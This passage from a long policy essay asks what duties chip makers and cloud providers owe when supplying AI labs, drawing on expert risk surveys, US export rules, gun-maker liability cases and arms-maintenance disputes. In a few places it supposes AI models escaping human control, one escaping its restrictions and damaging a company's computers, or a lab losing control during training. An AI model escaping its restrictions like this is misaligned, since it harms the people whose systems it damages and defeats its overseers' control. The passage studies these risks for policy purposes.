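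In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another group of 272 experts gave figures that look far higher, and judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nobody takes extra precautions. But the study's definition of catastrophic included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so an expert who expected one very expensive cyberattack could give the same answer as one who expected millions of deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also gave a high figure, 62% by 2050, when asked about an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. A supplier can't use either figure in a calculation about extinction.

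The answer also depends on who is asked. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% when the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the question. People who attend an event about AI risk are likely to be worried already. Forecasters in an earlier tournament disagreed even more. Their estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to about 37% at the 95th, according to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*.

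Well-known individuals are just as divided. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, who put the odds of events going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10% to 25%. It also quotes Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, puts the risk below 0.01%, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

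Other sceptics give reasons but no numerical estimate. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that AI has made remarkable advances in mathematics, his own field, but doubts that AI systems can keep redesigning themselves without human help until they far surpass us. He compares this to trying to make a living cell from ordinary chemicals, where researchers can produce many of the parts but can't get them to sustain one another. This argument against one route to catastrophe is much less reassuring about another, a terrorist using a model to design a pathogen, because that model wouldn't need to improve itself.

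*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the central ideas of AI safety. Some of them might worry more if they read more about it. People may also study AI safety because they are already worried, in which case the experts who know most about it aren't a neutral sample either.

These estimates show that a supplier can't treat the total risk as zero, since even the most sceptical ones give some expected deaths in the table. They can't support a precise figure, because nobody can check a forecast about extinction against past cases. The experts also estimated only the total risk, not how much it would fall if one cloud provider turned away one lab.

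A supplier that doesn't know whom to believe might average the estimates, but the highest ones would dominate the result. Giving equal weight to LeCun's 0.01% and an estimate of 5% produces about 2.5%. To bring the average down to 0.1%, the supplier would have to be about 98% sure that LeCun was right.

### Invented numbers

Critics can fairly say that the supplier is making the numbers up. A provider that wants the contract can choose 0.01% for the total risk and assume that competitors would replace nearly all the compute, while an activist can choose 37% and assume that competitors would replace none. Multiplying such guesses makes the result look like a measurement. Officials who assess an air force also have to guess, but anyone can check their guess against its many past raids, and there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes.

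The usual reply is that a supplier can't avoid judging probability, because if it ignores a risk that nobody can measure, it acts as if it were certain the risk was zero. That is a fair reply to someone who wants to ignore the danger, but it doesn't make the figures any more reliable.

It is better to use doubtful numbers to check whether a decision changes across the plausible range. For example, a provider might be able to spend $10 million on outside testing that would reduce the lab's own part of the risk by 1%. If the total risk is 5%, the testing would save an expected 400,000 lives at $25 each. If the risk is 0.01%, the cost is $12,500 per life. At one in a million, it is $1.25 million, which is still less than many governments will spend on road safety to save one person. The provider should pay for the testing in all three cases, so it doesn't need to know which figure is right.

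Whether to refuse the lab altogether is a harder decision. If refusing costs the provider $10 billion and prevents the expected deaths in the table, the cost per life saved is $12,500 when the total risk is 5% and $625 million when it is one in a million. The provider has to estimate the total risk to decide, and it should admit that its decision rests on a guess.

### Tiny probabilities that dominate every decision

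If a big enough harm can outweigh any improbability, anyone with a frightening story can control the supplier's decisions. A stranger might call and claim that a shipment of 100 chips will set off a chain of events that kills everyone. If the supplier thinks there is a one in 100 million chance that this is true, the shipment causes 80 expected deaths, and the supplier should apparently cancel it. A second caller might then claim that cancelling will kill everyone. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward.

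People worried about AI often reply that the probabilities aren't tiny. A 5% chance of disaster is much greater than the chance that a given house will burn down this year, and people insure their houses. This answers the objection for governments, which can affect the total risk, but not fully for a single supplier, which may raise the chance of disaster by only one in 10,000 or one in 5 million.

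A small probability of harm can still deserve attention when there is evidence behind it. Suppose a company sells weak cement for a dam whose collapse would kill a million people, and the cement raises the chance of collapse by one in 10,000. The expected harm is 100 deaths, and an engineer would be reasonable to object. The engineer can explain how the dam would fail and what tests would change the estimate, and there is no equally good argument that strong cement would flood the city. A caller who threatens a vast catastrophe without offering evidence can do none of this. Most claims about AI catastrophe fall between these two cases. Researchers can describe how a model might help someone make a pathogen and can test whether it gives that help, but claims about AI systems escaping human control are harder to test before an escape happens.

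A rule of ignoring every small probability would also fail, for much the same reason as the excuse of Glover's bandits, who each took only one bean from every bowl. If 500 suppliers each added one in 10,000 to the risk and ignored it as too small, together they would add 5 percentage points. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the researchers who surveyed the 272 experts warned of an "accountability sink", in which many parties share a responsibility and none takes it.

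It seems reasonable for a supplier to disregard a danger for which nobody can offer a mechanism or any evidence, but to take even a small increase in a well-supported danger seriously. No sharp line separates the two cases, and suppliers will be tempted to draw it wherever it costs them least.

### Benefits left out of the sum

Expected deaths measure only the potential harm. A lab that might cause a catastrophe might also discover medicines or make poor countries richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* therefore examines how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. A supplier that ignores this tradeoff could refuse work that would save more people than it endangers.

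But if the supplier counts only the harm that its own sale adds, it must count benefits in the same way. In the example, losing the provider reduces the risk from the lab by 2% because the lab can get most of its compute elsewhere. For the same reason, it should reduce the lab's useful work by only about 2%, so the provider can't count all the lab's medicines as a benefit of its sale.

Since the risk and the benefit shrink by the same proportion, the provider can compare the lab's whole risk with its whole benefit. At a total risk of 5%, the lab's tenth is 40 million expected deaths, so its work would have to save about as many lives to offset them. At 0.01%, it would have to save only 80,000, which one good drug might do. The neglected benefits are therefore a powerful objection if the sceptics are roughly right about the risk, but a much weaker one if the median expert is.

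Even if a lab's work is expected to do more good than harm, people could still object that a more careful lab might find the same medicines at less risk to everyone else. But extra care may take time, and some patients would die before the drug arrived.

In a survey described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey.

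### Catch-all controls on weapons of mass destruction

For some grave uses, export law already goes beyond its ordinary lists of controlled goods. The American rule on nuclear end uses, in *Title 15* of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a licence to send any item subject to the export regulations to most countries if the exporter knows the item will be used, directly or indirectly, in certain nuclear activities. Similar rules cover chemical and biological weapons, so a pump that can be exported to a dairy without a licence may need one if it is going to a nerve gas plant.

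The law is clearly more cautious here about which goods it covers, but it is less clear that it accepts a lower probability of harm as grounds for control. The catch-all controls use the same broad definition of "knowledge" as the other American export rules, and since 1996 that definition has included awareness of a "high probability". According to an article on NYU's compliance blog, American law has used that standard for bribes paid through middlemen since 1988. The degree of awareness that triggers the rules is therefore about the same whether the exporter suspects a nuclear weapon or something far less deadly. If an exporter saw a 2% chance that a customer was building a nuclear bomb, that would be terrifying, but people wouldn't normally call 2% a high probability.

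The phrase has no exact value either. In 2004 BIS proposed replacing it with "more likely than not" (*Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor*, 2006), but the older wording is still in force. One adviser quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could Soon Make More Use of High-Probability Knowledge Standard, Advisers Say* (2025) says the standard "isn't scientific" and that companies should be ready to defend their checks.

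Britain is more cautious about grave uses. Its standing licence for Typhoon parts requires an exporter to stop and make enquiries as soon as it has grounds to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction. Suspicion is a much lower threshold than high probability, but it is workable because the exporter may still ship the goods if its enquiries settle the doubt.

### The American guidance on training AI models

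On 13 May 2025 BIS applied the catch-all controls to AI. In BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the agency said that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in China and other countries under an American arms embargo, or in Macau. A company may therefore need a licence if it knows that a model will serve such a use and it does any of the following:

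- exports chips to a cloud provider, in any country, that will train the model for a company based in one of those places
- transfers chips already abroad for that purpose
- as an American person or company, provides support or services that may assist the training

BIS set no minimum amount of compute, and it warned companies not to "self-blind" to avoid needing a licence. It also said it might blacklist foreign companies that helped with such training, even if they had broken no rule. The law firm Miller & Chevalier pointed out in its *Trade Compliance Flash* that the statement puts cloud providers on notice about their Chinese customers, which may make it easier for BIS to argue later that a provider had "knowledge".

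The statement is guidance on existing rules. After BIS issued further guidance on 31 May 2026, Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* advised data-centre operators to keep considering the 2025 statement whenever they took on clients or added capacity.

The November 2026 rule on data centres with large Chinese customers covers many of the same cases but is stricter, because it applies whether or not the exporter knows of any weapons purpose. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the rule also narrows BIS's position since 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls. It has an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

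The November rule comes closer than the older catch-all controls to requiring more caution when the possible harm is greater, because officials no longer have to show that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies this partly by the danger that advanced AI could help develop more effective weapons of mass destruction. But it also mentions conventional weapons, espionage and disinformation, so the size of the worst harm is only one of its reasons.

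The 2025 statement probably matters most for smaller amounts of compute. If a data centre in Norway rents 200 H200s to a Chinese biology company, it provides about a quarter of the compute needed to trigger the November rule. An exporter would still need a licence for the chips if it knew the company was training a model for a biological weapons programme, but not if it thought this very unlikely and had seen no red flags.

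None of these rules cover a domestic lab. The 2025 statement applies only to models trained for companies based in China and the other listed places, and only to deliberate uses, whereas the fear about an American lab is often of an accident. The lab's cloud provider could still adopt the principle behind the British licence and treat a reasonable suspicion of a grave enough danger as a reason to stop and inquire. It wouldn't first have to agree with the lab on whether the probability of harm was 5% or 0.01%.

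## Gun makers' liability for how they distribute their products

A cloud provider that rents machines to a lab in its own country sells a lawful product to a lawful buyer, and no export rule applies. American gun makers have long been in much the same position. A manufacturer sells a pistol to a federally licensed distributor, the distributor sells it to a licensed dealer, and the dealer sells it to somebody who has passed a background check. The harm comes later, when that buyer or someone who gets the gun afterward shoots a person who had no part in the sales.

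Guns reach criminals by several routes. In a straw purchase, one person buys a gun for another who can't lawfully own it. Some dealers knowingly sell to traffickers, and burglars steal guns from shops and homes. A maker can do little about burglaries, but it might have some control over how its dealers sell. Some victims have sued makers under a theory called negligent distribution. They say the maker knows that a few dealers supply a large share of the guns used in crime and keeps supplying those dealers, when it could drop them or make them sell more carefully.

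### Trace figures and their limits

When police recover a gun, they can ask the federal firearms bureau, the ATF, to trace it. If the bureau's own records don't identify the first retail buyer, it asks the maker which distributor bought the gun, then asks the distributor and the dealer in turn whom they sold it to.

In 1998, 1,020 of the 83,272 licensed dealers and pawnbrokers (1.2%) had sold 57.4% of the guns that police traced to active dealers, according to the White House (2000). The average dealer in that group had sold about 109 times as many traced guns as the average dealer outside it. Hausman, in Small Arms Review, reports that about 330 dealers had 25 or more traces each and accounted for about 40% of the total, and that 86% of dealers had none.

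Raw counts of traced guns are a poor measure of a dealer's carelessness. Suppose a large shop sells 10,000 guns and police trace 30 of them, while a small shop sells 200 and police trace 20. The large shop has more traces, but a gun from the small shop is 33 times as likely to be traced. A dealer may also have many traces because thieves stole its guns. The ATF warned that a trace doesn't suggest the dealer committed a crime.

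The figures are also old, and newer ones are hard to get. From February 2000 the ATF required extra reports from dealers who had sold many guns that were traced soon afterwards. Most recently, the requirement applied to dealers with at least 25 guns traced in a year within three years of sale. *The Suppliers of America's Gun Violence Epidemic*, by the campaign group Brady, put these at 2% of American dealers. In June 2025 the industry's trade association, the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), said the ATF was ending the programme, which the association thought unfairly shamed law-abiding shops (The Outdoor Wire, 2025). A year later Brady sued to make the government release information about these dealers (Michigan Public, *Gun control group sues ATF over records release*, 2026). A gun maker can therefore know that the problem is concentrated among a few dealers without knowing which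 ones.

### *Hamilton v. Beretta* and the duty of care

In 1995 relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 manufacturers in a federal court in New York. Stephen Fox, whom a friend had shot and permanently disabled, later joined them. Nobody found the gun, but there was evidence that the friend had bought it from the boot of a car. After a four-week trial, the jury decided that 15 of the 25 remaining makers had distributed their guns carelessly, and awarded damages against three of them. Fox and his mother had lost $4 million, and each of the three owed a percentage of that equal to its share of the national handgun market. Beretta, with 6.03% of the market, owed $241,000.

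The federal appeals court then asked New York's highest court whether state law allowed this. In *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), the New York Court of Appeals unanimously said no. A person can sue for negligence only if the defendant owed them a duty of care, and the judges held that foreseeing a harm doesn't by itself create one. People generally have no duty to control what others do, even when they could. Courts make exceptions when a relationship, such as an employer's with its staff, puts the defendant in the best position to prevent the harm and limits who can sue.

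The makers had no such relationship with Fox. Several sales separated them from the shooting, and any of thousands of gunshot victims could have brought the same claim. Among other changes, the plaintiffs wanted makers to supply only established shops and to stop supplying dealers who sold at unregulated gun shows. The judges objected that this would cut off many responsible dealers, and said the plaintiffs hadn't shown that it would have prevented their injuries. They also rejected damages based on market share, because a maker with a large share might have been more careful than one with a small share.

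However, the judges left open a claim for negligent entrustment, which means supplying a dangerous object to someone the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. They thought a maker might have a duty not to sell to distributors if it knew or had reason to know that they were consistently selling substantial numbers of guns to traffickers. They added that if investigators identified a core group of corrupt dealers, that "might alter the duty equation".

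The plaintiffs' experts had said that makers could find such dealers by analysing trace requests. The judges replied that the ATF doesn't tell makers why it is tracing a gun or what it finds, and that amateur investigations could endanger undercover officers. These are good reasons not to expect gun makers to investigate dealers, but they are less convincing as an excuse for knowing nothing, because the ATF also contacts the dealer. Without putting undercover officers at risk, a maker could require its distributors to supply only dealers who report how many trace requests they receive.

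### The act of 2005 and Mexico's lawsuit

Cities and states were suing gun makers too, and in 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act to stop such cases. It bars civil suits against gun makers and sellers over harm from the criminal or unlawful misuse of their products, with several exceptions. One lets a victim sue a seller for negligence that consists of breaking a relevant statute. Another, called the predicate exception, is behind most of the recent litigation. It allows suits against a company that knowingly violated a state or federal law "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, if the violation was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the harm. Ordinary carelessness in choosing dealers isn't enough to qualify for this exception.

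Mexico tried to use the predicate exception in 2021, when it sued seven American manufacturers and a distributor. The Mexican government estimated that smugglers were bringing 200,000 guns a year into the country from the United States, as Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* recounts. Its case was that the makers had aided and abetted dealers' illegal sales to traffickers. It alleged that the makers:

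- supplied dealers they knew to be breaking the law
- failed to impose controls on their distribution chains, such as limits on what dealers could do
- designed and marketed guns to appeal to the cartels, including military-style rifles and guns with Spanish names, and didn't make serial numbers that criminals couldn't remove

A federal appeals court let Mexico's case go ahead in 2024. The judges thought Mexico's allegations were fairly similar to a hypothetical in which a gun maker, a distributor and a dealer stand together at the border. The maker passes ten guns along the line, and the dealer sells them to a group that includes eight well-known cartel agents. The maker then adjusts its advertising to please the cartel and sends more guns.

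The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in June 2025. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, excerpted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), contrasts two earlier cases. In *Direct Sales* (1943), a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month. The average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so he was buying at least 300 times as much by weight. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his largest orders and pressed him to buy more, even though officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. The Court upheld the pharmacy's conviction.

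In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of an attack by the terrorist group ISIS sued social media companies for allegedly knowing that the group recruited and raised money on their platforms and doing too little to stop it. The Court rejected the claim because the companies had treated ISIS like their billion-plus other users and had neither encouraged nor advised it. A company doesn't aid a crime merely by knowing that some customers misuse a product it offers to everyone, even if it could do more to prevent the misuse.

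Kagan thought the gun makers were much more like Twitter than like the pharmacy. Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale that a maker had assisted, so it needed to show help that was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". By Mexico's own account, the makers treated rogue dealers the same as honest ones. They also sold to independent distributors rather than to dealers. Mexico gave no reason to think that the makers tracked the conduct of individual dealers, and had not named the rogue dealers itself. Failing to police those dealers was an omission, which rarely counts as aiding and abetting. Many law-abiding Americans also liked the rifles and the Spanish names.

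The 2005 act made carelessness irrelevant, so the Court did not hold that the makers had been careful. It also did not give them complete immunity. Mexico might have done better with evidence that a maker knew of a particular corrupt dealer and gave that dealer special help to sell more. But the ruling also gives makers a reason to keep their distance, because a company that sells through middlemen and never asks about the dealers is safer in court than one that investigates them, finds a corrupt one and hesitates to drop it.

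### State laws that require "reasonable controls"

Several states have passed laws specific to the gun industry that are meant to fit the predicate exception. New York's 2021 law prohibits gun companies from knowingly or recklessly contributing to a danger to public safety through unlawful or unreasonable conduct. It also requires them to have reasonable controls to prevent theft, straw purchases and sales to traffickers. The state, its cities and people harmed by a violation can all sue without proving that the company intended harm. The New York Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) describes these provisions.

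The industry argues that such laws defeat the purpose of the 2005 act. In its brief, the NSSF (2026) accused the federal appeals court that upheld New York's law of approving the "nullification of federal law". This argument has some merit because a duty to behave reasonably is very close to the ordinary negligence claim that Congress wanted to stop. But Congress also said it objected to judges expanding liability without a vote in a legislature, and New York's legislature did vote. Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed that the law could stand but complained that "a mob of public and private actors" could enforce it, according to Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Nixes Challenge to New York Law Allowing Suits Against* (2026).

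On 15 June 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's appeal. This left New York's law in force but did not endorse it. The appeals court had decided only that some uses of the law would be valid. By then ten states had passed similar laws, according to an abstract by the law professor Linda Mullenix in *Mullenix on the States' Public Nuisance Firearms Statutes* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026). Virginia's law took effect in July.

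The industry has since had some success. *Third Circuit Issues Major Ruling About New Jersey Law Targeting Gun Industry* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in September a federal appeals court revived the NSSF's challenge to New Jersey's law, under which the state had sued Glock. The court didn't decide whether the law was valid.

Another case may help to define the exception. In February 2026, a federal appeals court set aside a ruling that the 2005 act barred a suit by two people shot outside a Washington school, according to FindLaw. The gun makers appealed, but the Supreme Court declined in December to halt the litigation, according to *Supreme Court Punts on Gun Industry's Latest Legal Fight* (Edwards, 2026). As of the end of 2026, gun makers are fairly safe from claims that they merely failed to police their dealers, but less so in states whose laws require them to do so.

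### Smith & Wesson's agreement of 2000

Smith & Wesson, a large manufacturer, had promised controls like these two decades earlier. In March 2000, facing lawsuits from many cities, it signed an agreement with the Clinton administration and several state and local governments. The company agreed to sell only through distributors and dealers who accepted a code of conduct. The code required them to finish a background check before every sale, however long it took, and to make anyone buying several handguns wait two weeks for all but the first. If too many recently sold guns from one dealer turned up in crimes, the company would act against that dealer and could cut it off. In return, the governments agreed to drop their suits against the company or not to sue.

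Gun owners boycotted Smith & Wesson, and some dealers stopped stocking its guns. Other large manufacturers refused to sign the agreement. Smith & Wesson's British owner, Tomkins, had bought the company for $112 million in 1987 and sold it in 2001 for $15 million plus debts. The Bush administration never enforced the agreement, which soon ceased to have any practical effect.

The terms were workable enough for a major manufacturer to accept, but the company suffered because it was the only one to accept them. Dealers who disliked the code could stock another maker's pistols instead. A law that binds every maker in a state removes that disadvantage. A chip company that imposed a similar code on its resellers would face less risk during a shortage, when resellers have few other suppliers, than during a glut.

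### When a chip reseller is a known bad distributor

Chip makers and cloud providers have no equivalent of the 2005 act. Someone harmed by their carelessness could bring an ordinary negligence claim, though a court might still reject it for the reasons given in *Hamilton*. The exception that *Hamilton* left open is also a sensible moral test for a company that exports accelerators through resellers. The test is whether the company knows, or has reason to know, that a reseller is consistently diverting substantial numbers of chips.

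Suppose a reseller in Southeast Asia orders 10,000 accelerators for its own data centre, which has enough electricity for only 2,000. A single server from an earlier order has also turned up in a Chinese military laboratory. The server alone proves little, because a later owner may have sold it. An order too large for the data centre's electricity supply is stronger evidence, much like the doctor's morphine orders. If the reseller can't explain where the other 8,000 accelerators will go, the chip maker has reason to know that it is dealing with a bad distributor. If the chip maker then offers a discount on the next 10,000, it starts to resemble the pharmacy.

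An AI chip maker can notice diversion far more easily than a gun maker can, because its orders are large, its customers are few, and a data centre is harder to hide than a box of pistols. It can't find every smuggler, but if it learns that one reseller's chips are repeatedly diverted, the honesty of most resellers is no excuse.

A lawful domestic lab is the customer the provider meant to supply, so there is no diversion. The lab can still resemble a gun dealer in that it passes on a dangerous product when it gives people access to its models. It would come close to being a known bad distributor if criminals repeatedly used its models to attack hospital computers, the provider knew this, and the lab kept restoring their access. Merely working on powerful models wouldn't be enough. The plaintiffs in *Hamilton* lost partly because they objected to whole categories of dealer instead of showing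 which dealers were corrupt.

Negligent entrustment is the closer comparison if the danger is that the lab will lose control of a model during training. The provider would be at fault for supplying the lab despite having good reason to think it would use the machines recklessly, for instance because the lab had twice ignored its own test results.

### Whether a few large customers make the duty stronger

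Most of the reasons for finding no duty in *Hamilton* apply less to a cloud provider that supplies a frontier lab.

| Reason | Gun maker | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the harm | Several sales away | Contracts directly with the lab |
| Ability to prevent it | Little power over distant dealers | Can switch off the machines |
| Knowledge of bad customers | Doesn't learn the results of traces | Knows each lab by name |
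| Cost to careful customers | Broad limits would cut off honest dealers | Can refuse one lab and supply others |
| Existing regulation | Licences and background checks | No licence for the sale |
| Number of possible victims | Thousands | Potentially everyone |

Having few customers also makes it cheaper to investigate them. If examining a gun dealer cost $5,000, a maker would have to spend $416 million to examine all 83,272 dealers licensed in 1998, but only about $5 million to examine the 1,020 with the most traces. A cloud provider with five frontier labs as customers wouldn't need anyone to tell it which ones to examine, because it could spend $5 million on each for a total of $25 million, which is small next to contracts worth billions.

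A provider also has a closer relationship with a frontier lab than Twitter has with its users. The provider and the lab negotiate for months, and the provider may own part of the lab or build a data centre for it. This doesn't make the provider an accomplice, because the lab's business is lawful, whereas the pharmacy in *Direct Sales* was promoting an illegal trade. But the provider can't describe itself as passive and indifferent, and it is hard to see why it should owe no more care than a company with a billion anonymous users.

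Gun makers know the harm their products can do, because thousands of people die of gunshot wounds every year. No AI lab has caused a catastrophe, so a provider has less evidence that any of its customers is dangerous. That is a good reason not to treat every lab as a rogue dealer, but it doesn't weaken the provider's duty to inquire, which is strongest where a seller can learn a lot with little effort or expense.

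Courts hesitate to recognise a duty to an unlimited number of people (the last row of the table) because one mistake could then bankrupt almost any business. In *Hamilton* the judges cited an earlier case in which the owner of a housing project had failed to repair the building's locks. The owner had a duty to protect its tenants from criminals, but no such duty to a passer-by whom an attacker dragged inside. This may be a reasonable limit on damages, but it would be absurd as a moral principle, because a supplier would owe less care the more people it endangered.

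### Harm that no court can repair

Damages are meant to compensate victims and make companies more careful beforehand. They cannot compensate the dead, and after a catastrophe that killed everyone there would be no plaintiffs or courts.

The threat of damages is also too weak a deterrent, because a company can't lose more than it has. Take again a supplier that adds one in 10,000 to the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and suppose it is worth $3 trillion. At $10 million a life, roughly the value American regulators use, the 80,000 expected deaths come to $800 billion. The supplier's expected bill is at most one ten-thousandth of $3 trillion, or $300 million, even if the survivors' courts hold it fully liable. A supplier that cared only about its own losses would therefore spend less than a two-thousandth of what the danger would justify on preventing the disaster. Insurance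 could increase the sum available, but no insurer could cover such a loss.

Gun litigation also depends on repetition. Lawyers can identify a careless dealer because police have repeatedly traced guns to it, and a court can then order changes that may prevent the next shooting. With an irreversible AI disaster, there may not be enough evidence to justify such an order until the disaster happens. Lawsuits over smaller accidents, such as a model escaping its restrictions and damaging a company's computers, could still expose careless labs and suppliers early, but they would help only if those accidents came first and had the same causes as the disaster.

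## Maintenance, spare parts and cloud services as continuing supply

No court could undo an AI catastrophe, so a supplier that begins to doubt a customer has to act before anyone gets hurt. Its options then depend on how much of its supply it can still withdraw. Christensen discusses this problem when he asks whether foreign governments may help rebels fight an oppressive regime.

He imagines three states helping the same rebels. One sends weapons, another sends troops, and a third sends jets for air support. If the rebels start killing civilians, the states that sent troops and jets can call them home immediately, but the state that sent weapons can only refuse to send more. The rebels will eventually run out of ammunition, but they can keep using the guns. Rebels are quite likely to start killing civilians, because a regime may punish people so harshly for joining a revolt that the rebels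 can keep up their numbers only by punishing people who stay out of it.

Christensen argues that weapons, unlike troops, keep giving rebels new advantages after the supplier has changed its mind. Troops also have lasting effects, since the soldiers they killed stay dead, but he points out that this is true of every kind of help. Training has the same drawback as weapons because it can't be undone. Christensen doesn't conclude that sending jets is better overall, because bombing often kills civilians. His point also applies to arms sales, since a government may change after delivery.

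### What stops working when a supplier stops

Depending on what it sells, a supplier of AI compute may be in the position of the state that sent weapons or the state that sent jets.

| What the customer has | What it loses if the supplier stops | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns and can maintain itself | Only the chips it hoped to buy later | As its own chips fail or become outdated |
| Chips that depend on the maker's software and repairs | Security fixes, new software and replacement parts | Fixes at once, computing capacity over years |
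| Rented cloud capacity | The use of the machines | Within minutes |

An accelerator can normally run without authorisation from its maker, and software that the owner has already installed keeps working, except for some management software that stops when its licence expires. If the maker ends support, the owner first loses help from engineers and fixes for newly discovered security flaws. Later, new AI programs may need software versions that the owner can't get.

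Chips also break. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 Nvidia chips, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, more than half the time because of faulty chips or chip memory. But many such faults need only a restart. If 5% of a customer's chips failed beyond repair each year, a cluster of 10,000 would still have about 8,600 after three years. Ending support would therefore do little to stop a dangerous project that takes six months.

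Christensen imagines weapons that the supplier could destroy remotely, which would make arming rebels as easy to reverse as lending them jets. A chipmaker could build a similar kill switch into its chips. But in August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips had none and shouldn't have any, because hackers could exploit them.

A cloud provider controls the machines, so it can stop a frontier lab's training run without a kill switch, by cutting off the lab's access. Labs regularly save copies of a partly trained model, though, so a lab with a copy elsewhere can resume training once it finds other machines. During a shortage, finding 50,000 accelerators might take months.

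Until the lab copies the finished model to its own computers, the provider is like the state that lent its jets. Afterwards, the provider can't recall the model, and the lab has something more like a weapon, which will stay useful whatever the provider does. A provider with doubts about a training run needs to resolve them before the run ends.

### Supplying again after learning more

In 2007 Saudi Arabia agreed to buy 72 Typhoons from Britain. BAE Systems could not have known that a Saudi-led coalition would start bombing Yemen eight years later. If the company had delivered the jets and left, it could reasonably have used that as a defence.

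But BAE Systems stayed, and its staff in Saudi Arabia helped to maintain the aircraft throughout the air campaign. By the end of 2016, UN experts and human rights groups had published detailed reports of unlawful strikes. Each time the company renewed its support after that, it made a new choice, as an exporter does when it keeps sending ammunition after a coup. It could no longer claim, as it could have in 2007, that it didn't know how the aircraft would be used. Letting a long contract continue is also a choice if the company can end it.

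The support seems to have mattered a great deal. A former BAE Systems employee told the Channel 4 programme *Dispatches* in 2019 that without the company's staff, no jets would be flying within seven to fourteen days. This is one person's estimate, and it can't have applied to the whole Saudi air force, which also flew American F-15s. The bombing also continued after the United States stopped refuelling the coalition's aircraft in November 2018.

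At about the same time, Germany halted arms exports to Saudi Arabia after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The ban affected German parts for the Typhoon, and Jeremy Hunt, then British foreign secretary, complained that it would prevent British companies from fulfilling their contracts. An air force can get through a ban on parts for a while by using up its stocks, but it can't build up a similar reserve of technicians.

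The British government said that its personnel had no part in choosing targets or carrying out strikes. If so, they did not jointly commit any unlawful strike, but a technician who keeps a bomber flying still contributes to its strikes. In 2019, litigation over Saudi export licences led ministers to stop granting new ones, but existing licences stayed in force and BAE Systems continued to support the jets.

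Britain had a better argument for continuing its support, because Yemen's Houthi forces were firing missiles and drones at Saudi cities, and withdrawing all support might have left people there with less protection. But Britain could have offered to maintain only as many jets as the Saudis needed for air defence. The Saudis might have used those jets for bombing as well, but they would have had fewer available.

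### Reliance, contracts and innocent users

A customer can object that it relied on continued supply. An air force that has trained its pilots and mechanics for one kind of jet can't switch to another within a year. If the seller ends support while a neighbour is preparing to invade, people who did nothing wrong may die. The customer's reliance is a good reason to give notice and to keep supplying whatever protects people, but it can't justify helping the air force attack civilians, because depending on a seller's help doesn't give anyone a right to that help in doing wrong.

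The seller may also have promised to supply the customer for several years. That promise is a reason to want better evidence before stopping supply, because a seller who breaks its contracts over rumours will treat some customers unfairly and will soon have fewer of them. But it doesn't entitle the seller to ignore good evidence of misuse. A man who lends his neighbour a car for a month may take it back early if he learns that the neighbour is using it to burgle houses.

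The objection that withholding support harms innocent users is harder to answer. If a chipmaker withholds security fixes from a Chinese cloud company because a police ministry rents some of its machines, criminals may break into hospital records stored on its other machines. In the domestic case, the cloud provider that a lab uses to train its next model may also host the lab's current chatbot, so suspending service could cut off millions of users.

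The provider can avoid much of this harm if it can stop only the dangerous work. For example, it could shut down the lab's training cluster and leave the chatbot running. If it can't separate the dangerous work from the rest, it has to compare the harms. Good evidence of a catastrophic risk would justify a lot of inconvenience to chatbot users, but the police ministry's use of a few machines might not justify exposing a hospital's patients to harm.

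### The court cases over F-35 parts

In September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 licences for exports that Israel might use in Gaza. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Challenge to export of military parts that might be used by Israel* (2025), the government had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with the laws of war there, and that there was therefore a clear risk of serious violations. But ministers exempted parts for the F-35, an American-designed fighter that Israel flies, unless exporters were sending them directly to Israel. Many British parts go into a shared pool that supplies every country in the F-35 programme.

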